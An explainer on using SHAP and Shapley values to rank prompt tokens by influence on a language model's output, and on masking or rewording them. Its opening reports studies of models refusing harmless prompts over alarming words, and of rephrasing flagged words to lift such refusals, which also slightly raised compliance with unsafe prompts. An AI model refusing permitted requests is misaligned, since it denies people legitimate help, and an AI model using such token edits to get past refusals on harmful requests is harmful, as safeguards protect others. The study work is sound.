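# Finding influential prompt tokens with SHAP and masking or patching them to change a language model's behaviour

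## What SHAP attribution and token masking are

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. A SHAP method takes one number computed from the output and divides it among the pieces of the input using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can gain together. For a language model, this ranks the words of the prompt by their influence on the answer. Masking means removing some of those words, for instance by deleting them or replacing them with a placeholder. SHAP uses masking to compute its numbers, and people also mask or reword the top-ranked words afterwards to see whether the model behaves differently.

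A typical use is to correct a mistaken refusal, such as when a chatbot declines to explain the history of the Taliban, apparently because of one sensitive word. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) opens with this example. The researchers built a set of 580 test prompts, 340 of them harmless requests that contain alarming words, and marked the words in each prompt that were likely to set off a refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the tokens that SHAP picked out matched the marked words with an accuracy of 0.82. The researchers then had a language model rephrase each prompt to avoid the flagged words, which raised the share of harmless prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 91.6% to 98.7%. Adding an instruction to ignore the flagged word raised it only to 93.0%. The share of unsafe prompts answered also rose slightly, from 68.5% to 70.0% with rephrasing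 and 71.0% with the instruction.

The 0.82 measures agreement with people's judgement of which word looks like the trigger, and people can be wrong about that. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces refusals in safety-trained Llama models to phrases that look innocent, such as ordinary requests for help. These phrases had appeared in harmful training requests, and the models had learned to refuse them even without the harmful part. Refusals became rarer as the researchers reworded the phrases to resemble the training requests less. Looking for the most harmful-looking word in the prompt would have missed these triggers, which is a reason to measure influence instead of guessing it.

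### From tokens to a score

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* splits the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" into eight tokens, with "Krusty" becoming "Kr" and "usty" and "Krab" becoming "Kr" and "ab". The model then assigns a probability of coming next to every token in its vocabulary, which for GPT-5 has about 200,000 entries. In the example, the most likely next token is "No", at about 36%. Software selects one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time.

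Researchers usually work with the logarithm of such a probability, the log-probability, which for "No" is about −1.02. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and the number becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the text before it. The natural way to compare two answers, A and B, is by their log-odds, $\log(p(A)/p(B))$, which is zero when the two are equally likely and positive when A is more likely. Log-odds also make changes in probabilities near 0 or 1 easier to see. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 is about as large a step in log-odds as going from 0.50 to 0.91.

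For a given model, these probabilities are a fixed function of the exact text, so even invisible characters can change them. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024), whose revised version covers newer models, gives an example. The prompt describes one flight that costs 200 dollars and takes five hours and another that costs 350 dollars and takes two, and the model must answer with one letter. Adding four invisible zero-width spaces after the question raised the probability that Meta's model Muse Glimmer picks the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. In log-odds, this is a change from about −0.25 to 0.12, and it made the cheaper flight the more likely answer. Asking the original question a thousand times would not have revealed this, because every repetition draws from the same distribution, so finding out what the answer depends on requires changing the text.

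### Dividing the score by the Shapley value

To turn a prompt into a game, the analyst first fixes an output score $f$, such as the log-odds of a refusal against an answer, and a set $N$ of $n$ units. A unit is a piece of the prompt that can receive credit: a token, a word, a phrase or a sentence. Game theorists would call it a player. A coalition $S$ is a set of units that are present while all the others are absent, whether by deletion, by a placeholder or by some other means. Write $x_S$ for the prompt that results. The prompt with every unit absent, $x_\emptyset$, is the reference, and the worth of a coalition is what it adds to the reference's score:

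$$v(S) = f(x_S) - f(x_\emptyset)$$

The empty coalition is therefore worth zero, and $v(N)$, the gap between the complete prompt and the reference, is the total to divide.

If every word had the same effect in all company, dividing the total would be trivial. One could add the words to the reference one by one and write down each change. But words interact. A price moves the answer one way after "costs" and perhaps hardly at all when it stands alone among blanks, so the change depends on what is already there when the price arrives. Any single order of adding the words would favour some of them arbitrarily. The Shapley value removes the arbitrariness by averaging over all $n!$ orders:

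$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\omega} \left[ v(P_i(\omega) \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i(\omega)) \right]$$

Here $\omega$ runs through the orders, $P_i(\omega)$ is the set of units that come before unit $i$ in that order, and the bracket is the change in score when $i$ joins them, which is its marginal contribution. Many orders put the same units ahead of $i$, so one can also sum over coalitions and weight each by how often it occurs:

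$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Here $\binom{n-1}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of the same size as $S$ that don't contain unit $i$. The two formulas give identical numbers. Ten units can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so for all but very short prompts, analysts usually estimate the average from a sample of orders.

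### A game worked by hand

Take an invented prompt with three units that matter. Units $a$ and $b$ are two alarming words, and either of them alone raises the log-odds of a refusal by 2. Having both raises it no further, because one was enough. Unit $c$ is a phrase that adds 1 whatever else is present. So

- $v(a) = v(b) = v(ab) = 2$
- $v(c) = 1$
- $v(ac) = v(bc) = v(abc) = 3$

In each of the six orders, whichever of $a$ and $b$ comes first adds 2, and the other adds nothing.

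| Order | $a$ adds | $b$ adds | $c$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each unit gets a Shapley value of 1, and the three values add up to the total of 3. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, get the same values with a different calculation that shows where the credit goes. They assign each group of units the part of its score that its smaller subgroups don't account for, then split that part equally among the group's members. In this game, $a$ and $b$ start with 2 each and $c$ with 1. The separate effects of $a$ and $b$ add up to 4, but the pair $ab$ is worth only 2, so the pair has an interaction of −2. Splitting this equally between the two words leaves each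 with 1. All the other interactions are zero, so $c$ keeps its 1.

Words with equal values can still affect the score differently. Unit $c$ raises the score by 1 in every order, while $a$ raises it by 2 in half of the orders and has no effect in the other half. The three values of 1 don't show this difference, which matters when changing the prompt. Deleting $c$ from the complete prompt lowers the score by 1, while deleting $a$ leaves it unchanged.

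### Why this rule and not another

Schemes other than averaging over orders might also sound reasonable, so the case for the Shapley value rests on a theorem that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) sets out the theorem's four conditions, which translate to prompts as follows.

Efficiency requires the values of all units to add up to $v(N)$. The Shapley value meets this condition because the marginal contributions within any one order add up to $v(N)$. Under symmetry, two units that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same value, as $a$ and $b$ do above. The null player condition gives zero to a unit that never changes the score. Additivity requires that when two games on the same units are combined by adding their scores, each unit's value in the combined game equals the sum of its values in the separate games. The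 log-probability of a two-token answer is the sum of two log-probabilities, so a word's credit for the whole answer is its credit for the first token plus its credit for the second.

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four conditions. Additivity is the most open to challenge, and Serrano regards it as mainly a mathematical convenience, less compelling as a principle of fairness than the others. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young replaced additivity and the null player condition with the requirement that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games receive the same amount in both. The Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies this requirement together with efficiency and symmetry.

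The theorem does not determine which game to use. Mohammadi stresses that the division is fixed once the analyst has stated the units, the reference and the scale of the score, and that changing any of them can give the same word a different value. The four conditions also concern the fair division of a total, so they do not guarantee that removing the unit with the most credit will change the score the most.

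### From dividing surpluses to explaining models

Shapley studied how to share a surplus among players who had earned it together. In one of Serrano's examples, a parliament has 100 seats and a bill needs 51 votes. One party holds 35 seats and five others hold 13 each. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the large party turns it from losing to winning only when it joins third or fourth. This happens in a third of all possible orders, so the party's Shapley value is 1/3.

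Štrumbelj and Kononenko extended this approach to individual predictions by treating the features of one case as the players and the model's prediction as the payoff. They objected to methods that hide one input at a time. In the expression "1 OR 1", hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so both values seem irrelevant and nothing is left to explain the result. Their method looks at every subset of the inputs. With both values hidden, and 0 and 1 equally likely for each, the probability that the result is 1 is 3/4. Revealing either value raises that probability to 1. The Shapley value splits the gain of 1/4 equally, giving 1/8 to each value, just as it gave $a$ and $b$ equal credit above.

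Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They observed that six existing explanation methods all have the same form, a base value plus one number for each input. They then set three requirements. The base value and the numbers must add up to the model's output (local accuracy), and a missing input must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every context, the input's number must not fall (consistency). Among methods of this form, only Shapley values satisfy all three. Lundberg and Lee define the worth of a coalition of inputs as the model's expected output when only those inputs are known, and the base value as the average prediction when none are. Mohammadi's flight prompts instead use a reference line in which an underscore replaces each absent word.

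SHAP is easy to confuse with other ways of highlighting tokens, such as attention weights and integrated gradients. Attention weights are internal quantities that set how much the model draws on each token's representation at a particular layer, whereas SHAP changes the input and measures the effect on the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which, like SHAP, divides the difference between two outputs among the inputs. It does this by adding up the output's slope along a path from a baseline to the actual input, so it needs the model's gradients, while SHAP can work from outputs alone.

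### Attribution and intervention

The method has two steps, which measure different things. The first, attribution, divides a score among the pieces of the prompt. For the flight question, Mohammadi split the prompt into 49 units and computed a value for each. For Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two travel times together made up only 11.2% of the total absolute value. The largest single value by absolute size, −1.30, belonged to the "B." at the end of the instruction "Answer with a single letter, A or B." Adding this piece lowered the log-odds of answering "A" by 1.30 on average over the orders in which pieces were added. That average covers thousands of partly blank prompts that nobody would send, as well as the real one, and it does not predict what the model would do if someone reworded the instruction.

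In an intervention, someone picks a unit of the prompt, masks it or replaces it with other text, runs the model on the new prompt and compares the output with the original. Attribution also uses masking, but it averages over the results from the masked prompts, whereas intervention tests the effect of a particular edit.

Accurate attribution doesn't guarantee that an edit will work. In the game with $a$, $b$ and $c$, the values are exactly right, but deleting $a$ leaves the refusal as likely as before. An edit can also succeed when the attribution behind it is poor. Yuan and colleagues had a model rephrase their refused prompts, which could change the wording in many places besides the flagged word. They compared the results with leaving the prompts unchanged, not with rephrasing around words that SHAP had ranked low. The gain from 91.6% to 98.7% is good evidence that rephrasing helps, but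 the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing which word to avoid.

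## Choosing the output score, the units and the replacement for absent tokens

Before computing Shapley values, the analyst has to define the game by choosing the output score, the units and the replacement, which is whatever stands in for an absent unit. Mohammadi compares these choices to deciding which product attributes to vary in a consumer survey. Two analysts who choose differently are answering different questions, so they can compute exact values for the same model and prompt, rank the prompt's words differently and both be right.

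### The output score

When the model has to pick one of two answers, their log-odds are the most direct score. Mohammadi's flight prompts ask for a single letter, so the first token of the reply is the answer. The score comes from the probabilities of "A" and "B" at that position, rescaled to add up to one. The analyst therefore needs both probabilities. Some commercial models provide none, and others provide them only for a few top candidates, which may not include both "A" and "B". The analyst can then sample the reply many times and count the answers, but this takes more calls and adds some random error.

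Log-odds measure only the probabilities of the two answers relative to each other. If a word makes the model start an explanation instead of answering "A" or "B" as instructed, both probabilities may fall by the same proportion, and the score won't change.

Changes in probability near 0 and 1 are easier to see in log-odds. If $f$ is the log-odds, the probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, and a small change in $f$ changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. That factor is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001. Mohammadi saw this effect with Google's Gemma 4 31B. The probability of the cheaper flight never rose above 0.001, however many blank lines followed the flight question, so the model looked completely stable. But its log-odds moved over a range of 5.19, which would take the probability from 0.07 to 0.93 if centred on even odds.

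The scale also changes how credit is divided between words. If two words each add 3 to the log-odds, starting from even odds, each gets a credit of 3 on the log-odds scale, whichever is added first. On the probability scale, the first word added raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.95, and the second raises it to just under 1. Each word then has a Shapley value of about 0.25, yet deleting either one from the complete prompt lowers the probability by less than 0.05. The scale alone creates this interaction, which makes the words look redundant. Log-odds are better for finding out what pushes the model, and probability is better for finding out whether anyone would notice the effect in its answers. With Gemma 4 31B, nobody would have noticed, because the model would have answered "B" practically every time.

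Longer answers need a different score. The usual one is the log-probability of a fixed response, which Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average over the response's $\ell$ tokens:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The analyst generates a response $y$ once, from the complete prompt. For every masked prompt $x$, the analyst feeds the model $x$ followed by $y$ and records the probability of each token in $y$. The model generates no new text for the masked prompts, so there is no sampling noise. But the analyst needs probabilities for tokens they specify, which is easy with open weights and often impossible through a commercial interface.

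This score depends on one exact wording. If a masked prompt leads the model to give the same answer in other words, the score falls although the meaning hasn't changed. For example, a refusal can begin with "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that", but a fixed response covers only one of them. The score also doesn't compare the response with an alternative. An instruction to answer with a single letter may make both "A" and "B" more likely. The log-probability of "A" includes this shared increase, so it counts towards the instruction's influence, but it cancels in the log-odds of "A" against "B".

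If the model returns only text, the analyst can generate a new answer for each masked prompt and measure its similarity to the original answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried five similarity measures. One compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Another, BERTScore, uses embeddings to compare the two texts token by token. On a summarisation task with DistilBART, a small model from before 2025, the rankings from the five measures correlated at 0.68 to 0.95 with one another but only 0.43 to 0.58 with the ranking from log-probability, so switching from log-probability to similarity can reorder the units considerably. The researchers recommend log-probability where it is available, because its rankings held up best when they judged them by other scores. BERTScore came closest to log-probability among the text-only measures.

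Similarity scores compare whole answers, so they can understate a change in one important word, such as "safe" becoming "unsafe". For code, the measure can at least take account of structure. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use CodeBLEU, which compares two programs by their text, syntax and data flow. They rejected the more obvious score, whether the program passes its tests, because if the original program and the one from the masked prompt both fail, both score zero and there is no difference to divide among the prompt tokens.

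The remaining option is to have a classifier or a second language model rate each answer, for example on whether it is a refusal. This too needs only text from the model under study, and it can detect the same property in answers that are worded differently. However, the SHAP values then depend on the rater as well as the model. If the classifier recognises refusals by the word "sorry", tokens that make the model apologise will get credit for making it refuse. Like passing tests, yes-or-no verdicts and five-point ratings change in jumps, so a word that brings the model halfway to a refusal adds nothing to the score until another word makes the model refuse. A classifier's log-odds, if available, avoid these jumps.

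### The units

Token values are often hard to interpret. It is unclear what a score for the "usty" in "Krusty" means, and deleting it leaves a fragment nobody would type. Models also split text differently, so token values from two models can't be matched one to one. The splitting may also affect the scores. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) scored the tokens of seven prompts on eight small models. The label "Question", which the models kept whole, scored high, while "Passage", which they split in two, scored lower.

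Mohammadi uses words as units, since people write and can change words, and every model receives the same ones. A number and its unit of measurement, as in "5 hours", form one unit because they mean one thing together. The comma after a price is a separate unit, so the price's credit belongs to the price alone. Each line break is also a unit. Spaces always stay, because removing one would join the words on either side.

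A prompt has fewer phrases and sentences than tokens, so analysing them takes less computation, and they are closer to what someone would edit. However, a sentence's value doesn't show which of its words affected the score. Grouping can also change the values of units outside the group. Suppose three words raise the score by 3 when all of them are present and have no effect otherwise. Each has a Shapley value of 1. If two of them are merged into a phrase, the phrase and the third word are equally necessary, so each gets 1.5. The third word's value has risen even though the model and the prompt are the same. Merging can also hide opposing effects. Two words with values of +2 and −2 that don't interact with anything make a phrase with a value of 0.

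A chat model receives the user's text inside a template, whose special tokens mark where the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's message and the model's reply begin. These tokens should not be units, and should stay fixed in every coalition. Without the one that opens the reply, the model may continue the user's message, and the score then measures the effect of a broken format. Mohammadi masks only the text inside the template. For Muse Glimmer, the template also includes a fixed opening to the reply, so that the first token the model generates is the answer.

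Monteiro Paes and colleagues usually leave system prompts out of the attribution, along with the template and punctuation, which suits their aim of finding the parts of a document that a summary or answer relies on. But fixed text is part of the reference, so it receives no attribution even if it determines the answer. Anyone who suspects that a system prompt causes refusals has to treat its clauses as units. Mohammadi does this with short descriptions of a customer, such as "You are a consumer", placed in the system prompt before the flight question.

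#### Coarse units first, fine units where they matter

A long document has too many words to treat each as a unit, so MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, starts with large units and divides only the important ones. For example, it can score the sentences, split a few that score above a threshold into phrases or words, and then score the resulting mixture of whole sentences and smaller pieces. The attribution step can use any of three methods: leaving out one unit at a time, applying a variant of SHAP that needs less computation because it is limited to each unit's neighbourhood, or fitting a linear model to the scores of masked prompts.

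To test the rankings, the researchers deleted up to a fifth of the tokens, starting with the top-ranked text, and plotted how far the score fell. A larger area under this curve means that the ranking found text that mattered more. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, a routine in the standard SHAP software that divides the input into spans of tokens, and allowed PartitionSHAP at least as many model calls. MExGen did better on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The gap was widest for Llama-3-8B answering questions about short passages, where the SHAP-like version of MExGen scored 57.0 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. With Flan-T5-Large on the same task, the scores were much closer, at 61.1 and 58.8. PartitionSHAP did better only with Flan-UL2 summarising news articles, scoring 33.2 to MExGen's 32.0. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

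The simple method of leaving out one unit at a time also beat PartitionSHAP on the same seven combinations when it used MExGen's units. This suggests that a good part of the gain came from dividing the text sensibly. The attribution method also mattered, since an off-the-shelf version of the linear method did clearly worse than MExGen's version with the same units and number of model calls.

#### Units that fit the task

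Vitale and colleagues' FeatureSHAP uses units that a programmer would recognise. When the prompt describes a program to write, a language model splits it into pieces such as the main task, a constraint or the required output, without changing any characters. When the prompt is code to summarise, a parser splits it into the function's header and its top-level statements. The language model's splits were fairly consistent. Over ten runs, a prompt's most common split appeared 86% of the time on average. The model's splits also matched a person's better than splitting at full stops did.

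The main test inserted an irrelevant sentence into the prompt, such as one about zebras navigating caves, and kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same. The sentence should then receive almost no credit. In code generation, FeatureSHAP gave it between 1.0% and 2.9% of the total on average, depending on the model. TokenSHAP, an earlier method that uses tokens as units, gave it 4.4% to 10.2%. FeatureSHAP also ran the model on only about 7 masked prompts per explanation, compared with about 142 for TokenSHAP, which reduced the cost with GPT-4.1-nano from about 1.5 cents to 0.2 cents.

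These gains are real, but the test shows only that irrelevant text gets little credit, not that the relevant parts get the right amounts. Even the correct Shapley value of the zebra sentence need not be zero. The filter establishes that the sentence has no effect on the complete prompt, but the sentence could still affect the output when half of the instructions are missing, and the Shapley value counts those cases too. A further problem, which Vitale and colleagues acknowledge, is that the model may rely on cues that don't follow the boundaries a programmer would draw.

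### What to put in place of an absent unit

Deletion is the simplest replacement, and both MExGen and FeatureSHAP use it. It needs no special access to the model and adds no odd symbols to the prompt. But it shifts the position of every later token and puts words next to each other that were apart. Sometimes the result is a fluent sentence with a different meaning, as when "not" is deleted. The drop in score then reflects both the missing word and the new meaning.

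A placeholder, such as Mohammadi's underscore, shows where text is absent. The remaining words keep their order, although token positions can still shift if a one-token underscore replaces a three-token word. Mohammadi deletes absent line breaks and the punctuation after a value instead of replacing them, because an underscore directly after "$200" would fuse with the price. The drawback of a placeholder is that it is also text, so a model may react strongly to a row of underscores or treat it as a form to fill in.

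An attention mask keeps the token in the input but stops the other tokens from attending to it. This avoids inserting a foreign symbol, and it avoids shifting the other tokens' positions as long as the software doesn't renumber them, which some libraries do by default. Masking attention requires running the model oneself, and the gaps it leaves in the sequence of positions rarely occur in training.

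Random tokens from the vocabulary avoid dependence on any one symbol, but they add meanings of their own. A single draw might insert something alarming, so the analyst has to average over several draws. Text filled in by a language model reads more naturally. Shilpika and colleagues describe one such method, ReAgent, which swaps tokens for plausible alternatives and measures how far the probability of the output falls. But if the sentence makes the missing word obvious, the replacement will often be the same word or a synonym, and the original word will seem unimportant.

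Shilpika and colleagues' own method, Probabilistic Attribution, does away with the single replacement and averages over the whole vocabulary. Let $r$ be the model's response to prompt $x$, $x_{i \to t}$ the prompt with token $t$ in position $i$, and $x_{-i}$ the rest of the prompt. The score of token $i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(r \mid x)}{\sum_t p(r \mid x_{i \to t})\; p(t \mid x_{-i})}$$

The denominator is the probability of the response when the token in position $i$ is unknown. It averages over all possible tokens $t$, weighting each by its probability given the rest of the prompt, $p(t \mid x_{-i})$. Language models predict only forwards, so they don't supply this probability directly, but it can be calculated with Bayes' rule. For each $t$, it is the probability of $t$ given the text before it, times the probability of the prompt text after it given everything up to and including $t$,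 divided by the sum of these products over the vocabulary.

A positive score means that the actual token makes the response more likely than the alternatives do on average, and a negative score means the reverse. In one case, a negative score led to a useful edit. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a muddled reply to a prompt with a "Passage" about the Cassini space probe and a "Question" about its launch date. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the model preferred a token that would complete the word "Sentence". With "Sentence" as the label, the model correctly answered 1997, and the made-up word "Passentence" worked just as well.

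The method has no settings to tune, and in tests on six models it mostly did better than five other attribution methods or came close to them. But the tests used only seven prompts, and none of the models had more than 1.7 billion parameters. The method tries every token in the vocabulary at every position, which took hours of GPU time. Its score is not a Shapley value, because it covers only one missing token in an otherwise complete prompt. Extending it to coalitions would mean summing over every combination of possible replacements for the missing tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, two missing tokens already have ten billion combinations.

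### Fixed, marginal and conditional references

The replacements above are of three kinds. A fixed reference always uses the same stand-in, such as nothing or an underscore. A marginal reference averages over stand-ins drawn without regard to the remaining words, as with random tokens. A conditional reference draws stand-ins that are likely given the remaining words, as a good filler model or Probabilistic Attribution does. Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP is conditional, since it uses the expected output given the inputs that are known.

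Conditional references produce plausible text, but they can give credit to words that the model ignores. Suppose that a prompt contains "Paris" and "France", and the model's score is 1 if the country is France and 0 otherwise, whatever the city. Under a marginal reference that almost never draws "France", the country gets a value of 1 and the city 0. Under a conditional reference, the filler restores "France" when "Paris" is present. Either word alone then brings the score to 1, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2.

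Both divisions are legitimate. The conditional one measures both the information a word carries about the rest of the prompt and how the model uses that word. It is misleading here for someone who wants to edit the prompt, because changing "Paris" to "Lyon" would have no effect. A fixed or marginal reference is usually closer to what an editor needs, but it produces stranger text.

### Prompts unlike anything in training

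The Shapley formula averages a unit's effect over random orders, in which the unit is equally likely to arrive first, last or anywhere in between. With the 49 units of the flight question, about half of the average comes from prompts in which fewer than half of the words are present. Models are trained on little text like this, and Mohammadi calls their responses to it extrapolation. A large value may therefore reflect a word's effect among underscores more than its effect in a normal question. When Mohammadi restored only the "B." of the answer instruction to a prompt of underscores, Muse Glimmer's log-odds moved by 4.94. Removing it from the complete prompt moved them by 2.00.

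The same problem affects tests that delete the top-ranked tokens and measure how far the score falls, since part of the fall may come from the damage to the text. Removing only a few units at a time, as MExGen's linear method does, can limit the problem by keeping the masked prompts close to the original. However, the results are then not averages over all coalitions, so they are not strictly Shapley values.

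Another way is to use possible edits to the prompt as the units, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon. Mohammadi calls this the edit game. An absent edit leaves the original wording in place, so every coalition is a complete question that a person might have written. With ten edits and a change in price as the eleventh unit, there are 2,048 versions, few enough to run them all and get exact values. This game is more relevant to someone planning to reword a prompt, if they already have candidate edits, but it can't find influential words that nobody has thought of changing.

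### How much the choices matter in practice

Mohammadi tested all three choices on one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, with sixteen versions of the flight question, and measured the share of the total absolute credit that went to the two prices and two travel times. With words as units, underscores as the replacement and log-odds as the score, the median share was 19.1%. Eight alternatives changed either the replacement (to deletion or one of five draws of random tokens) or the score (to the probability of "A" or its logarithm), and the median stayed between 16.4% and 24.6% under all of them.

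Changing the units had a much larger effect. The last column of the table shows how much credit four units would have if all units had equal credit.

| Units | Number | Median share of prices and times | Four equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word | 49 | 19.1% | 8.2% |
| Phrases, such as "costs $200" | 10 | 40.8% | 40% |
| The four values, and everything else as one unit | 5 | 64.7% | 80% |

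The middle column alone could support the conclusion that the model mostly ignores the prices and times or that it mostly relies on them, depending on the units chosen. Part of the rise comes from the mechanisms described earlier. A phrase takes in the credit of the words around the price, opposing words cancel inside a large unit, and credit for interactions divides differently. But much of the rise comes from the number of units, because four units are likely to hold a much larger share of the credit when there are five in total than when there are 49. Relative to an equal split, the share for prices and times is highest with single words as units and lowest with five units, the reverse of what the raw percentages suggest. Mohammadi gives the 8.2% equal share as arithmetic, not as a threshold, and the other two equal shares deserve no more weight.

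The stability under other replacements is only partly reassuring. It concerns a total over four units, which can stay the same while individual words change places in the ranking. All the replacements tested also produce broken text, so their agreement can't rule out a shared error. The tests covered only one model and one kind of question. An analyst who plans to edit the three top-ranked tokens should check whether the same three rank highest under a second replacement.

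### What to declare

Because the values have no meaning apart from the game, anyone who publishes them needs to describe the game fully enough for someone else to play it:

- the exact model version and the complete prompt, including the chat template, the system prompt and any other text that stays fixed
- the output score and its scale, along with the fixed response, similarity measure or rater behind it
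- the rule for dividing the prompt into units, and how many there are
- the replacement for each kind of unit, and the score of the reference, since this is the point from which all credit counts
- whether the values are exact or estimates, and how large the error is

Mohammadi recommends writing these decisions down before the model answers any prompt. An analyst who makes them afterwards can keep trying groupings until the expected word ranks highest, perhaps without realising it.

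## Computing the values and their error

Each unit can be present or absent, so a prompt with $n$ units has $2^n$ coalitions, and computing any unit's exact Shapley value requires scoring all of them. Mohammadi's edit game, with eleven units, takes 2,048 prompts. The flight question takes 32 in its coarsest version, which has five units, and about 563 trillion with all 49 units.

SHAP values can be computed exactly when only a few phrases matter. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) explain the sentiment score that FinBERT, a small financial language model from 2019, gives to a company's report of strong earnings for the quarter. They treat three phrases as units and choose a neutral replacement for each. Keeping or replacing each phrase gives eight possible prompts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the original sentence scores 0.94 and the fully neutral version −0.04. Of the 0.98 difference,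 "strong" contributes 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and the mention of the quarter −0.02. These values have no sampling error because the calculation uses all eight prompts.

### Sampling orders

For longer prompts, the simplest estimator averages over a random sample of orders:

1. Put the units in a random order.
2. Run the model on the reference and record the score.
3. Add the units one at a time in that order, run the model after each addition, and credit the unit with the change in score.
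4. Repeat for $T$ orders and average each unit's credits.

One order of 49 units takes 50 prompts, but all orders share the reference and the complete prompt, so Mohammadi's 1,000 orders take at most about 48,000 different prompts. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average however few orders the analyst draws. Captum, an open-source library from Meta, offers this method as Shapley Value Sampling. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a sentence about a lawyer in Florida, with his name, city, state, occupation and pronoun as the units. With five units, running all 32 possible prompts would have given exact values.

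The spread of a unit's credits across the orders shows how far the average may be off. If $\Delta_i^{(t)}$ is the credit of unit $i$ in order $t$ and $\hat\phi_i$ is the average, the standard error is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{se}}(\hat\phi_i) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\Delta_i^{(t)} - \hat\phi_i\right)^2}{T(T-1)}}$$

For Muse Glimmer's answer to the flight question, Mohammadi lists errors of 0.02 to 0.05 log-odds for the main words. The "B." at the end of the instruction has a credit of −1.30, so it is clearly influential. The price of \$350 has a credit of −0.03 with an error of 0.02, so it could be pushing the answer in either direction. To compare two units, the analyst should take the difference of their credits within each order and compute the standard error of that difference. The two travel times differ by 0.17 with an error of 0.04, so that difference is real.

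The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. Mohammadi checked this using Qwen 3.8 27B on a ten-unit version of the question, which is small enough to solve exactly. The largest error in any unit's value was 0.21 log-odds with 100 orders, 0.071 with 1,000 and 0.025 with 10,000. No exact solution is available for comparison in the 49-unit game, but increasing the number of orders from 1,000 to 10,000 changed no value by more than 0.063.

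Comparing the sum of the estimated values with $v(N)$ detects programming mistakes but not sampling error, because the sum is already correct after one sampled order of the tokens, when the individual values may still be far off.

The number of orders needed depends on how the values will be used. With 100 orders instead of 1,000, the computation would need only 5,000 prompts, and the standard error for "B." would be about 0.16, still small next to its value of 1.30. That would be enough to find a few strong tokens to edit. The ranking of the weaker words would be unreliable, since many of their values are no larger than the errors.

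The permutation method in shap, the standard Python library for SHAP, runs each order both forwards and in reverse to improve the estimate. If units interact only in pairs, one order and its reverse give exact values, because each unit of a pair joins after the other once and their interaction is split equally. Interactions among three or more units need more orders. Suppose the score is 1 if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all present and 0 otherwise. The order $a, b, c$ gives all the credit to $c$, and the reverse gives it all to $a$. Averaging the two gives $a$ and $c$ 1/2 each and $b$ 0, although each unit's Shapley value is 1/3.

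### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, gets to the same values by fitting a linear model:

1. Choose a set of coalitions and run the model on each.
2. Give each coalition $S$ the weight $\pi(S)$ below.
3. Find one number per unit such that the sum of the numbers in each coalition comes as close as possible to its worth $v(S)$, by weighted least squares, while the numbers of all units add up to exactly $v(N)$.

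$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The formula has no finite value for the empty and the complete coalition, so the method matches those two exactly and fits the rest. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fitted numbers are the Shapley values if the fit includes every coalition.

This holds even when the linear model fits the game badly. In the earlier game with two alarming words, $a$ and $b$, and a phrase $c$, all six remaining coalitions have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit gives each unit 1. The fit is wrong by 1 for four of the six coalitions. For example, it predicts a worth of 1 for $a$ alone, but the true worth is 2. The fitted values are still the exact Shapley values, so a poor fit does not indicate a wrong attribution.

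With 49 units, the 98 coalitions that have just one unit present or just one absent carry about 23% of the total weight, so it makes sense to run these first and sample from the rest. Sampling introduces error, and the fit doesn't give a standard error as simple as the one for sampled orders. The simplest way to see how large the error is is to repeat the whole calculation with a fresh sample. Captum also includes KernelSHAP, which Miglani and colleagues present as a special case of LIME, an older method that explains an output by fitting a simple model to the outputs for similar inputs.

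### Partition and Owen values

Someone who passes text to the shap library without choosing a method gets neither of these. The default for text is the Partition method, which needs fewer prompts because it divides the credit along a tree:

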